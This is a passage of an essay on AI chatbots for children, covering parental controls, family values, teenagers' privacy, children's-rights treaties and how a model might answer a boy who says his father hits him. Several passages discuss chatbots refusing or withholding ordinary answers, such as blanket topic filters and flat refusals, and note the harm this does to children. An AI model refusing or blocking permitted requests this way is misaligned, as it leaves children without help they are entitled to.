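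Still, parents have always had help passing on their values. They use Sunday schools, grandparents, tutors and picture books, and few people think that this exceeds their rights. The Confucian philosopher Mencius recommended that fathers have someone else teach their sons. He argued that a father who corrects his own son will end up angry and the two will become estranged, and he said this was why people in ancient times taught each other's sons.

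A Sunday-school teacher, however, has agreed to teach the faith and usually believes it. She can notice when a child is upset, and she can refuse to give a cruel lesson. Parents are free to look for a willing teacher, but no one is obliged to accept. Similarly, a religious publisher may build a chatbot for families who want one, but other companies don't have to.

*Moral Education in the Liberal State*, an article in the Journal of Practical Ethics, argues that political liberals should let reasonable citizens choose the worldview in which state-sponsored schools educate their own children. If that is right, parents could claim the same choice over an AI tutor that a government buys for every pupil. They would also have a better case against a private company if two or three firms supplied nearly all the models that children use, because parents might then find no provider willing to teach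 their values.

Letting parents exclude messages also causes problems. A pupil in Maryland could leave the classroom, but the boy is alone with the toy. If his parents rule out any suggestion that crying is acceptable, and the toy refuses to answer when he asks whether he is bad for crying, he may still learn from the refusal that crying is unacceptable. The toy could comfort him without taking a side, but a persistent seven-year-old will ask again.

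Parents also have a stronger case for excluding values than for excluding facts. A mother may reasonably object if a chatbot urges her daughter to become an engineer instead of a homemaker, but her objection is much weaker if the girl asks whether women can be engineers and the chatbot says yes. Swift denies that parents may keep children ignorant of other religions, partly because everyone else will later have to share a society with those children. Galston would give the mother more freedom than Swift does, but even he would not let her raise a servile child, and a girl who doesn't know she could earn her own living will find it hard to refuse other people's demands.

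Both claims should weaken as the child grows. A trustee eventually has to hand over what he holds, and Swift thinks parents should make more room for a child's own judgement as she becomes able to question theirs. Douglas's question about the Amish teenagers applies here. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot about leaving her parents' faith has views of her own, and neither her parents nor the company can speak for her.

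## How much should parents be able to set?

Parents may have a good claim to keep a company's values away from their child, but the main chatbots give them few ways to do so. The settings mostly control whether and when a child can use the product, and which features are available.

### What the main chatbots offer

The ChatGPT column below is based on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* as of late November 2026, and applies once a parent has linked their account to a teenager's. The Meta column draws mainly on Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, which covers parents who supervise a teenager on Instagram or Messenger. Google describes the settings for children under 13, or under the equivalent age in their country.

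| | ChatGPT, 13–17 | Meta AI, 13–17 | Gemini, under 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Parent can turn off voice, images and some other features | Open to teens by default | Closed until a parent turns it on |
| Hours | Quiet hours block use | Time limits and breaks for the whole app | No separate setting described |
| Topics | One switch for sensitive content | Parent sees up to ten topics from the past week | Fixed filters |
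| Memory | Parent can turn off saved memories | No setting described | "Keep Activity" unavailable |
| Alerts | Self-harm, disordered eating, some violence | Suicide and self-harm | Email when the child first uses it |
| Family's values | No setting | No setting | No setting |

ChatGPT's sensitive-content switch covers a fixed list that includes graphic material, viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. Parents can't add subjects to the list. Trained reviewers check serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert is sent to the parent, who gets a short description but not the conversation. OpenAI doesn't intend its violence alerts to cover fiction, political discussion or "general anger", so a teenager who types that he hates his grandmother shouldn't trigger one.

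Meta's controls have changed several times. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised that parents would be able to block AI characters, though not Meta's assistant. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters altogether. It added the self-harm alerts in July (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*) and extended the topic list to its separate AI app in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). According to the headline of a Japanese report on the same launch, CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), parents can manage topics and content, which would go further than seeing a list.

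Even so, choosing topics isn't the same as choosing values. None of the settings in the table lets a parent tell the model that the family is Hindu, or that a child should hear an elder out before arguing. The closest is ChatGPT's study mode, which guides a pupil with questions instead of just giving the answer. Parents can turn it on for every new chat, which means choosing one view of how children should learn. A company could easily build a similar setting for family values by adding a sentence written by the parent to the product's instructions.

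Smaller companies and toy makers may already offer something like this. In 2025, Apple and Microsoft let parents block AI features, and Amazon let them restrict content and time on Alexa+ Kids, according to *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Settings also have to work. The Family Online Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's earlier controls with a simulated teen account in November 2025 and found that they were enforced late and that the account was exposed to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but it still warns that a changed setting may apply only to new conversations, so a parent who changes a setting after a worrying chat could find that the chat continues as before.

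### What 24 parents asked for

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 about what they would want a chatbot to do. They first had a small OpenAI model invent children's questions and answer them, then removed duplicates, leaving 66 exchanges. Four other parents rated how realistic each exchange was and how much it would worry them. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that the four parents disagreed about.

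The children in these exchanges ask how to get around a school's website block, start a small fire in a bedroom, open a door without a key, lie about their age, hack an account to catch a cheating partner, play with fire or knives while their parents watch, and get only perfect scores. They also ask what happens if the stove stays on, and request a naked picture, a realistic story about hurting someone and a cruel joke about a schoolmate. One child writes only "I love you". Each parent reviewed as many exchanges as possible in 45 minutes, saying what worried them, how they would change the reply and what they would want to know about it.

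The parents' changes fell into five groups. Most parents wanted several of them, depending on the exchange.

| What the chatbot should do | Parents (of 24) | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the child's understanding | 19 | Explain why the request is a problem |
| Investigate and empathize | 17 | Ask what the child is struggling with |
| Defer to other support | 16 | Suggest a parent, counsellor or helpline |
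| Refuse or remove material | 14 | Leave out ideas the child hadn't asked for |
| Match the child's age | 9 | Replace the word "asphyxiation" |

The child's question often worried parents more than the answer did. Twenty parents thought a child in one of the exchanges might have harmful intentions, and 13 complained that the chatbot had missed what the child really meant. Both concerns are about a child's motives, which a filter for forbidden subjects can't detect.

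Driscoll and colleagues report that parents also wanted answers to fit their family's values. The evidence is weaker than for the five groups, because the researchers didn't count this preference separately and none of the exchanges concerned religion, dating or duty to relatives. In this study, family values mostly meant household rules, such as which apps a child may use. The question about perfect scores is the closest to a dispute over upbringing. The chatbot answers that mistakes are "totally okay", and a parent who believes in training a child to a high standard might not want it to say that.

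The parents disagreed about a chatbot's refusal to explain how to open a locked door without a key. One wanted it to tell the child that "if the door is locked, there's a reason for it". Another thought that the question had more than one innocent meaning, and that a flat refusal made the chatbot seem broken. Some disagreement was inevitable because the researchers had chosen exchanges that divided parents. But even parents who shared a worry proposed different remedies, so a company can't work out the reply a parent wants from the worry alone.

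Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and 8 wanted summaries. Each parent tended to want the same kind of report whatever the exchange was about, and parents of younger children asked for more information. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that customizing the replies may matter more than customizing the reports.

Ten of the 24 parents responded to fliers around a university campus, and the other 14 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The study gives no figures for their ethnicity, religion or income. All but one had used a chatbot, whereas most parents in the ten countries UNICEF surveyed had not. The sample therefore can't represent American parents, or parents in Lagos or Jakarta. Parents elsewhere could have quite different preferences about monitoring. The Chinese parents in the Virginia Tech thesis, who felt more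 need than the Americans to know about their child's emotions, might want transcripts more often, though nobody asked them about this.

Driscoll and colleagues didn't interview children either, so nobody asked them whether "ask your parents" would be a welcome answer. The paper does cite earlier research in which children often got round restrictions, and heavy reliance on restrictions left them worse at regulating themselves.

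### One request, six settings

Suppose a Catholic mother wants a chatbot to answer questions about religion within the family's faith. A few weeks after a funeral, her nine-year-old daughter asks it, "Where is Grandad now he's dead?" A company could turn the mother's request into at least six different settings.

| What the setting does | What the girl might read |
|---|---|
| Withholds the topic | "I can't talk about that. Shall we do something else?" |
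| Refers it to the parent | "Your mum would like to talk about that with you herself." |
| Changes the tone | "I'm so sorry about your grandad. People believe different things about what happens when someone dies." |
| Presents the view as the family's | "Your family is Catholic. Catholics believe his soul lives on, and they hope he is with God." |
| Asserts the view as true | "Your grandad is in heaven with God." |
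| Reports the conversation | Any of these, while her mother gets a message about it |

Withholding is harder than it looks because the software has to decide what counts as religion. The girl's question is also about grief. A broad filter would block her history homework on the Crusades and a question about a classmate's headscarf, while a narrow one would let through much of what her mother wanted to keep out. If the software refuses to answer, the girl may also conclude that she shouldn't ask about death.

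Referral leads to the conversation the mother presumably wants. In the interviews, ten of the 24 parents asked for a chatbot to defer to them or to the family in at least one exchange. But referral depends on the mother being available, and a woman who has just buried her father may find this question especially hard to answer. It also suits a nine-year-old better than a 15-year-old, who may have typed the question because she didn't want to ask at home.

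A gentler tone would help the girl whatever her family believes, and a company has little reason to refuse it. But it doesn't give the mother what she asked for, because it doesn't change what the answer says.

Presenting the view as the family's works better. The girl learns what Catholics believe and that it is a belief, and the company says nothing false whether or not God exists. If she asks "But is it true?", the model can say that Catholics believe so, that other people don't, and that her mother can explain why she believes it.

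It has weaknesses too. Catholics differ in what they believe, and the model's version of the faith may not be the one she hears at home. Her mother could correct it with a note, but the experiments with guides to local customs suggest that a model would follow the note even if the note misdescribed the faith. A small child may also take whatever follows "Catholics believe" as fact. And if the model never mentioned any other view, attributing the belief to Catholics would make little difference.

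Asserting the view as true is the most literal way to follow the mother's request, and it causes the most trouble. If a Hindu family next door chose the same setting, their son might read that his own grandfather will be reborn. The company would then have told two friends incompatible things about death, each as fact, and they might well discuss them. The answer could also be more certain than the religion's own teaching supports. The Catholic Church teaches that some souls need purifying before they reach heaven, so a careful priest might hesitate to tell the girl where her grandfather is. A Catholic publisher's chatbot could at least teach the faith sincerely, but a general company can't do that if it asserts whatever each parent selects.

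Reporting a child's questions to her parents changes what is safe for her to ask, even if the AI's replies stay the same. For this girl, a report may be a kindness, because her mother would learn that she is still thinking about her grandfather. A report about an older child's doubts could start a family crisis.

A general chatbot could let parents choose its tone, have it refer certain questions to them, and have it present their beliefs as the family's own. Parents could also block a narrow topic, as long as the chatbot tells the child who made that choice. It shouldn't state a contested religious belief as fact, even if parents ask it to. How much it tells parents about the child's conversations should depend on the child's age and on what the information would reveal. Some requests are so harmful that a company must refuse them in any form, but a request to help raise a child in a religion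 isn't one of them.

### When parents disagree

Now suppose the girl's father doesn't believe in God. If either parent can restrict what the chatbot says, the stricter parent always wins. If both must agree before anything changes, the parent who prefers the company's default wins. The company has to pick one of these rules, and neither is neutral.

ChatGPT lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time, which avoids the question of whose settings should apply when parents disagree. Whoever links first controls the settings. The teenager can also unlink, so a 15-year-old with divorced parents could leave her mother's settings and accept an invitation from her father. This also affects safety, because OpenAI sends alerts to the linked parent, who may not be the one at home with the child that night.

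Presenting beliefs as people's own works better than the other settings when parents disagree. The model could say: "Your mum believes that Grandad's soul lives on. Your dad thinks that death is the end, but that we can keep loving people and remembering them." A setting that has the model assert one view as true leaves out the other parent's view. But both parents would have to be willing to let a chatbot describe their beliefs, and some would rather argue it out themselves.

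A company could let either parent turn on alerts about serious danger, but require both to agree before the model withholds a subject or speaks for the family. The mother still wouldn't get the setting she wants if the father refused, though she could tell her daughter about heaven herself.

### A teenager's privacy

Six years later, the same girl asks Meta's chatbot whether people can stop being Catholic. Meta sorts teenagers' questions into 16 broad topics, one of which is "Spirituality", and a supervising parent can see the topic but not the question or the answer. Beside "Spirituality" is a list of what it covers, and the parent sees "traditional faiths", "alternative faiths" and "spiritualism" whichever one the question was about. Her mother might see "alternative faiths" after a question about Easter and draw the wrong conclusion. "Relationships" is just as broad, covering friendships,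 families, couples and self-identity.

A vague label protects some of the girl's privacy, but it can alarm a parent without telling them anything useful. Meta advises parents to look at the topics with their teenager and use them to start a conversation. That is good advice for a family that can discuss religion calmly, but a daughter who expects anger may take her questions to another chatbot, perhaps one with weaker protections.

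A few of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed brought up children's privacy themselves. Some would monitor less as a child grew up, so that an older child could ask for help without expecting a parent to read it. Others thought safety should come first. The researchers propose making privacy the default and requiring parents to give a purpose and a time limit when they want to see more. An alert might lead to a short talk with the child. If the parent still needed more information, the child would be told about the increase in monitoring, which would return to its lowest level once the worry had passed.

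This proposal works better when a child is in danger than when she disagrees with her parents. A parent who learns that a 15-year-old is thinking about suicide may be able to save her life, which is a strong reason to break a confidence. Learning that she has doubts about God doesn't help a parent protect her in the same way. ChatGPT's alerts broadly follow this distinction, covering serious safety risks but not religious doubt. Some parents would answer that losing the faith is the gravest danger their daughter could face. They can ask her about it, but a company that reported her doubts would take away her chance to decide when to tell them.

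### Letting the child know

Teenagers can see which settings apply to their ChatGPT account but can't change the ones a parent manages while the accounts are linked. On Meta's products, they see the same list of topics that their parents see. Both arrangements depend on the child finding and understanding a settings page, which a seven-year-old usually can't do.

When a parent has restricted a topic, the chatbot has to explain this to a young child in the reply itself. It could say "Your mum asked me to leave questions about God to her", which is short, true and something a child can act on. If it falsely says "I don't know anything about that", a child who later discovers the truth has a reason to distrust both the chatbot and her mother.

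When the model speaks for the family, hiding the setting from the child causes a worse problem than disclosing it. Some parents will object that telling a child about a forbidden subject makes it more attractive, and they may be right. But a girl who doesn't know that her mother chose the answer about heaven may think that a machine reached the same conclusion independently, and find the belief more credible as a result. If she knows where the answer came from, she can ask her mother about it or disagree with her.

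The AI's wording also matters. "Your family believes" implies that the girl believes it too, and at 15 she may no longer do so. "Your mum asked me to tell you what Catholics believe" doesn't assume that she agrees.

### Families who never open the menu

Many families won't use even a well-designed menu. In the interviews, 21 of the 24 parents had a child who had used a chatbot, and 10 of those 21 had never monitored or adjusted that use. The parents had volunteered for a study about children and AI, and nearly all used chatbots themselves, so other parents are likely to do less. Some don't know that their child uses a chatbot, so they have no reason to look for its settings.

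What happens to these families depends on the default. A child under 13 can't use Gemini through a supervised account until a parent turns it on, and Google doesn't offer it to supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically puts users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. They get its protections whether or not a parent has linked an account, but quiet hours and study mode stay off until someone turns them on.

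Requiring a parent's permission keeps the company from influencing a child without the parents' agreement. It also shuts out children whose parents are busy, can't read the menu's language or have never used AI, including some who most need help with homework. Automatic protection reaches those children, but it also applies the company's ideas about upbringing to them.

More elaborate settings could widen this gap. A mother with time, good English and some experience of chatbots could write a careful paragraph about her faith and how she wants the model to discuss it, while a father with equally strong convictions and two jobs might never learn that the setting exists. A company could narrow the gap by asking parents two or three plain questions in their own language when they set up the account, rather than leaving them to find the options in a menu. Driscoll and colleagues also recommend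 asking about the child's age and the parent's preferences during setup. But this works only if a parent is present at setup, and many teenagers open accounts on their own.

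## Where does respect for family values stop?

In a chatbot's settings, a father could ask it to insist on good manners, to leave religion to him, or to tell his 14-year-old daughter that she must accept the marriage he has arranged for her. A company could reasonably agree to the first two requests, but it should refuse the third, even if all the father's neighbours agree with him. That refusal is part of a welfare floor, the minimum protection of a child that no cultural norm or parental setting may remove. The floor must be high enough that the company doesn't help adults to hurt children, but not so high that it imposes the company's own idea of a good childhood on every family.

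### Two standards for overruling a parent

Doctors and judges have argued for decades about when to overrule parents who refuse treatment their child needs. In the United States, they usually ask what is in the child's best interests. *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) quotes the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who define this standard as acting "so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". Taken literally, that definition would let a court overrule any parent who chose the second-best option.

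Diekema, an American paediatrician, thinks the child's best interests are the wrong test for overruling parents. People disagree about what is best, and a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for her son may believe that he would lose his salvation by having it. Doctors also tend to count only medical interests. And nobody holds parents to this standard in ordinary life, where they have to divide time and money between several children. Diekema points out that he exposes his children to a measurable risk when he takes them in the car to fetch his morning coffee, yet few people would say he must stay at home.

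Diekema proposes a harm threshold instead. The state may step in only if the parents' decision significantly raises the child's risk of serious harm compared with the alternatives. He adds conditions that build on Joel Feinberg, the philosopher who made the open-future argument. Diekema wrote about hospitals, so the second column of this table is an extrapolation.

| Diekema's condition for the state | A matching question for a chatbot |
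|---|---|
| The parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm | Would following the parent's setting do the same? |
| The harm is imminent | Is there time for a person to look at the case? |
| The refused treatment is necessary to prevent it | Does the child need this information or contact to be safe? |
| The treatment is of proven efficacy | Is there evidence that this kind of reply helps? |
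| The treatment isn't a serious risk itself, and is clearly better than the parents' choice | Could the reply make things worse at home? |
| No less intrusive option would prevent the harm | Would a smaller step be enough? |
| The state would act in all similar cases | Would the company treat a family of another religion the same way? |
| Most parents would find the intervention reasonable | Would most parents accept the reply if they read it? |

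Refusing insulin for a diabetic child easily meets every condition for intervention. Colin Newmark's case was harder. Chemotherapy offered him less than a 40% chance of surviving an aggressive cancer, and Delaware's Supreme Court let his Christian Scientist parents refuse it because the treatment was itself dangerous. When intervention is justified, it should still be narrow. In Diekema's example of an unvaccinated child with a deep, dirty wound, the state may insist on a tetanus vaccine but may not give a chickenpox vaccine on the same visit. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old how to get help against a forced marriage has no reason to criticise her family's dress code as well.

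Saunders (2020) reports that others now speak of a growing "harm consensus", though the view also has critics. One objection is that "harm" depends on values as much as "best interests" does. To the Jehovah's Witness mother, losing salvation is the worst harm, so a court that orders the transfusion has rejected her theology, even if it doesn't say so. Diekema accepts that judging harm always involves interpretation, but thinks that with the harm threshold people at least argue about the right question.

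Another objection to the harm standard is that a child can be lonely, bored and badly taught without being at risk of serious harm. Under the best-interests standard, adults still have to ask what would help such a child. In hospitals, the choice between the standards may matter less than it seems. Diekema and colleagues (2024) argue in *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making* that the rival principles for intervening converge.

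A company can use both standards for different decisions. When it chooses its own default, it overrules nobody, so it should aim for the child's good. To refuse or bypass a parent's instruction, it needs evidence of serious harm. But it should loosen Diekema's condition that the harm be imminent. He wrote it for a state that can take custody of a child, and telling a girl where to find help is much less intrusive. If her family plans to marry her off in two years, she needs that information well before the danger is imminent.

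### Guidance, duties and protection in two treaties

Under Article 18 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), parents have the primary responsibility for raising their child, and the child's best interests should be their basic concern. Article 5 requires governments to respect the guidance that parents give, as well as guidance from the wider family or community where local custom gives them a part in raising children. This could include the grandmother who thinks that big boys don't cry.

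Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects parental guidance in how children exercise their own rights, but the guidance has to fit the child's "evolving capacities". Article 14 applies the same rule to religion, so a mother can direct her daughter's faith much more at nine than at 15.

Other articles limit this authority. Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on anything that affects them. Adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity, but the article does not give children the right to decide. Article 19 requires governments to protect children from "all forms of physical or mental violence", including violence by parents, and it has no exception for custom.

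Article 30 protects a minority child's right to share in the group's culture, religion and language. A chatbot that kept nudging a Kurdish girl towards the majority's habits would work against the article's purpose. But the right belongs to her, so it doesn't entitle her elders to force a custom on her.

Children can contribute to these questions. UNICEF consulted 10- to 17-year-olds in seven countries about their best interests online. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) reports that AI came up in all seven, even though it wasn't a specific focus of the research.

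The Organization of African Unity's *African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child*, adopted in 1990, has much in common with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The two differ mainly on children's duties and harmful customs.

| | UN Convention | African Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | "A primary consideration" for courts, officials, lawmakers and welfare institutions | "The primary consideration" for any person or authority |
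| Children's duties | None listed | Work for family cohesion, respect parents and elders at all times, help them in need |
| Harmful customs | Governments must work to abolish those that damage health | Governments must also work to eliminate those that discriminate by sex |
| Child marriage | Not named | Prohibited, with a minimum age of 18 |
| Discipline at home | Must involve no violence | Must be humane and respect the child's dignity |
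| Privacy | No arbitrary interference | The same, but parents may exercise reasonable supervision |

The African Charter requires children to respect their elders "at all times". But ACERWC, the committee that interprets the Charter, says in its *General Comment on Article 31 of the African Charter* (2017) that children have no "overarching duty of obedience" and may question orders. Children keep all their rights even if they neglect their responsibilities, and adults can't use those responsibilities to justify child marriage, genital cutting or corporal punishment.

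The committee does treat caring for younger siblings as a normal part of family life. The ten-year-old who walks her brother home would be doing what the Charter encourages, unless the work began to interfere with her schooling or left her no time to play. A chatbot that followed this approach could tell her that her father deserves respect and help her explain to him why she minds missing football.

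Both treaties bind governments, and neither mentions AI. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children* (December 2025) turns the UN Convention into ten requirements for governments and businesses. It covers systems that children use or that affect them, including those not designed for children, and the content and interactions those systems produce. A company therefore can't avoid responsibility by describing its chatbot as a product for adults.

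UNICEF's update to its *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* has ten requirements, up from nine, but none specifies what a model should do when a parent's wishes conflict with a child's. The update puts regulation, oversight and compliance first and adds a requirement to respect human and child rights through responsible AI practice. It also names children's best interests alongside their development and well-being, and has new material on AI companions.

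The ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, which UNICEF and other UN bodies signed in November 2025, calls for AI that suits different cultural contexts, for human oversight, and for confidential ways for children to report problems. But UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) notes that few jurisdictions have adopted rules specifically for chatbots, so companies still set many of the minimum protections for children themselves.

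### Is the floor Western?

A sceptic could object that these treaties present one culture's idea of childhood as a universal standard. On this view, Western lawyers saw children as holding rights against their families, and rich countries then judged everyone else by that idea. The anthropologist Jo Boyden argued similarly in 1990 that policymakers were exporting a Western ideal of childhood as a protected time without work. *The Decolonisation of Children's Rights* (2020) discusses the UN Convention's links with colonialism.

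The history of campaigns against genital cutting gives sceptics reason to be suspicious. Brennan's *The Influence of Cultural Relativism on International Human Rights Law* (1989) recounts how the practice became widely known in the West in the late 1970s and how Western anger led to international efforts to eradicate it. A California company that corrects African families through a talking toy might seem to continue that history.

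The drafting record of the UN Convention partly supports the objection. Poland proposed the Convention, and a working group met in Geneva each year from 1979 to 1988 to expand a 19-point draft into 54 articles. According to Cultural Survival, this took so long because of social and legal differences between states. Only Algeria, Ethiopia and Senegal were African among the 25 commission member states listed at the 1986 session (UN Commission on Human Rights, 1986). Asian countries had a larger presence, with Bangladesh, China, India, Iraq, Japan, Pakistan and the Philippines among the participants listed in the 1988 report (UN Commission on Human Rights, 1988).

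Attending a meeting doesn't prove influence over it, but the drafters did make room for other traditions in the final text. It recognises *kafalah*, a form of guardianship in Islamic law, as a way to care for a child who can't live at home, and its article on adoption applies only to countries that allow adoption. UVA Law's *Child Health*, a list of drafting documents, includes proposals from Senegal and India.

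Every country except the United States has since ratified the UN Convention (UNICEF USA, 2026). The United States signed it in 1995, but no president has sent it to the Senate for approval. American opponents argue that it would let officials come between parents and their children and would override state laws. Some of the strongest opposition to the treaty as a threat to parents therefore comes from the West. This makes it hard to describe the dispute as the West favouring children's rights and the rest of the world favouring parental authority.

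Near-universal ratification of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child doesn't show that families agree with it, because governments, not families, ratify treaties. Some governments also limited what they accepted. Several Muslim-majority countries entered reservations about freedom of religion or about anything that conflicts with Islamic law, and Singapore declared that Article 19 doesn't forbid the "judicious" use of corporal punishment. Agreement therefore seems firmer on serious abuse than on smacking or a child's freedom to leave a religion, and a company should be more cautious about including rules on those two issues in its minimum standards.

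The African Charter is better evidence that the floor isn't simply Western. The *Introduction* (2024) to a commentary by African scholars reports that governments adopted the Charter without dissent, and that it came into force in 1999 after 15 had ratified it. Its preamble endorses the UN Convention, so the two aren't independent. But the Charter is stricter on child marriage, which would be odd if African governments had accepted such limits only to please outsiders.

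People who invoke culture may also be defending their own position within it. Cao argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that governments give culture little weight in areas such as trade but much more in human rights, where they can still use it to justify women's subordination. A father may tell a company that early marriage is his people's custom, but his daughter belongs to the same people and may disagree.

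In a 1981 book on child abuse across cultures, the American anthropologist Jill Korbin offered a way to tell cultural difference from maltreatment. She distinguished practices that are acceptable in one culture but look abusive to another from treatment that a parent's own community would condemn, and from harm caused by conditions such as poverty, which parents often can't control. Her examples of the first included Western habits, such as making small children sleep alone or letting them cry, which many other societies would find cruel.

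Korbin's distinction helps a model avoid calling a family neglectful because a seven-year-old looks after a baby where that is normal, or because the house has no running water. It also helps the model avoid accepting tradition as an excuse for a father who burns his son when his neighbours would be horrified. But families who arrange genital cutting usually have their community's approval, so the minimum standard has to depend on how serious the harm is as well as on local acceptance.

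### Sorting the practices

The treaties, the harm threshold and Korbin's distinction together give a rough division. The last column describes a reasonable policy for a company, though no treaty spells it out.

| | Examples | What a parent's setting can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | Injury, sexual abuse, severe neglect, forced or child marriage, genital cutting | Nothing that defends the practice or hides sources of help |
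| Contested cases | Lawful smacking, shaming, strict gender roles | Keep the model from volunteering criticism, but not from answering honestly or offering help |
| Ordinary difference | Chores, prayer, modest dress, long homework, formal address, restraint of tears or anger | Shape advice and examples within what the company offers |

Some distinctions in the table need care. An adult who agrees to meet a partner chosen by her parents is taking part in an arranged marriage, which is an ordinary cultural difference. If she can't refuse, it is a forced marriage. A chatbot often can't tell which it is from a first message, so it should ask whether she feels free to say no.

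Smacking is contested mainly because law and expert opinion conflict. Sweden banned it in 1979, and more than 65 countries now prohibit all corporal punishment, including at home. Elsewhere, including every American state, parents may legally use at least some physical discipline. The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child says it rules out all corporal punishment, however light, and the African committee on children's rights counts corporal punishment as abuse. Nearly every country that still allows smacking has ratified the Convention. Long-term studies find no benefit from physical punishment, so a company has good grounds for never recommending it, but weaker grounds for telling a child that a father who smacks within the law is an abuser.

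Shaming ranges from reproaches that are common in many families, such as "What would your grandmother think?", to public humiliation, such as a mother posting a video of her son's bed-wetting for everyone he knows to see. Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child covers "mental violence" but does not define where it begins. A model should give most weight to whether the shaming is public and repeated, and whether the child seems frightened or hopeless.

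Gender roles vary just as much. The African Charter's ban on customs that discriminate by sex could cover a girl who washes the dishes while her brothers play. A model that applied the ban this strictly would reject the practices of a great many loving households. Under the harm threshold, the model would probably reserve refusals for rules that keep a girl out of school, harm her health or prevent her from saying no to a marriage. If she asks whether it's unfair that she does the dishes, the model can still take her complaint seriously and help her raise it.

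A practice can be lawful and still be too harmful for a company to assist. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court limited states' power to regulate conversion therapy. This therapy tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, and medical bodies widely condemn it. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Doctrinal Incoherence and the Harm Principle in Parental Medical Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the Court did not decide the case on the risk to children. A company can still refuse when a parent asks its chatbot to persuade a gay son that he must change.

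The treatment of circumcision suggests that the floor has a Western bias. Many Western countries let parents circumcise boys for religious reasons but forbid every form of genital cutting for girls, including a ritual prick that removes no tissue. Cutting usually does far more damage to girls than circumcision does to boys, and it has no medical benefit, so treating the two practices differently is defensible in general. But this doesn't explain why the prick should count as a clear violation when removing a boy's foreskin doesn't. The line partly reflects what Western societies are used to, and a company that adopts it should admit this.

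### "Dad hits me when I get bad marks"

Suppose a ten-year-old boy types this sentence in a country where parents may lawfully smack. It could describe a slap on the hand last year or a beating with a belt every month. The model doesn't know whether the boy is injured, or whether he has a bad mark in his bag today. It could begin like this:

> "I'm sorry that happens. You're not in trouble for telling me. Are you hurt now, or scared about what might happen at home today?"

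The reply asks whether the boy is in immediate danger, without accusing his father of a crime or suggesting that bad marks explain the hitting. If the boy is injured, or his father has threatened him or used an object, the model should give him the emergency number and urge him to go to a safe adult nearby. Otherwise it can ask one open question, such as "What usually happens?" It shouldn't press for details, since repeated or leading questions can shape what a child later tells an investigator.

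The boy may ask whether his father is allowed to hit him. If the model is sure of the local law, it should answer truthfully:

> "The law here lets parents smack, but it doesn't let them injure you. Some countries don't allow any hitting. You can ask for help either way."

If he asks whether he deserved it, the model should say no, and that adults can help with a bad mark without hitting. This takes a side on a contested practice, and his father could object. But a neutral answer would leave a frightened child thinking he might have earned a beating, and no setting should be able to require neutrality here. The model can also offer help with the schoolwork, as long as it doesn't imply that his safety depends on better marks.

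The usual advice to "talk to your parents", which models sometimes give even when a relative may be the one harming the child, could be dangerous here. The boy's mother may be his best protector, or she may be afraid of his father too. An aunt might repeat everything to his father, and a teacher may come from a school where staff also hit pupils. The boy knows these people and the model doesn't, so it could ask:

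> "Is there a grown-up who stays calm when you have a problem, and who wouldn't tell Dad before you're ready?"

The model should also offer a children's helpline. Child Helpline International (2026) has more than 150 members in over 130 countries and territories. It warns that AI bots aren't suitable for emergencies, but acknowledges that children may tell bots things they wouldn't tell a person. Giving a boy like this only a phone number may end the conversation, so the model could also help him plan his first sentence, perhaps "I want to talk about what happens when I get bad marks." The company has to keep the numbers current, because a disconnected line could convince him that nobody will answer.

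### Whether to tell a parent

If a boy tells a chatbot that his father hits him, an automatic alert to a parent, like those some chatbots send about self-harm, could go to the father. Alerting the mother is safer only if she has her own account, doesn't share her phone and isn't afraid of her husband, and the company is unlikely to know any of this. So a company shouldn't automatically notify anyone in the household when a child reports harm by a family member.

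Ordinary monitoring can expose the boy too. His father may be able to read a transcript, a weekly summary or the screen of a shared tablet. The company should leave anything a child says about being hurt at home out of parental reports, but a gap in a transcript could make his father suspicious. Summaries that never include quotations would reduce this risk. The company should tell every parent about this rule during setup, so that it doesn't single out any family. Some parents will object that the rule goes against their right to supervise, but even the African Charter, which explicitly protects that right, limits it to "reasonable" supervision.

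The model must also be honest with the boy. It shouldn't promise to keep his secret if staff may review the conversation or his father could find it on the device. It can say, "Someone who uses this tablet might be able to read this," and tell him how to contact the helpline from another phone.

Contacting the police or child protection services is a much bigger step. Where smacking is legal, they may do nothing except tell the father who reported him. In other places they may be too quick to remove a child from home, especially from a poor or minority family. Diekema's preference for the least intrusive option suggests reserving this step for signs of grave danger. A trained person should make the decision and take the boy's wishes into account where possible.

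When grave danger is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a million children use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are in grave danger at home. A detector that catches 90% of those children and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be right. Calling the authorities after every alarm would be justified only if a correct call did at least 11 times as much good as a mistaken call did harm.

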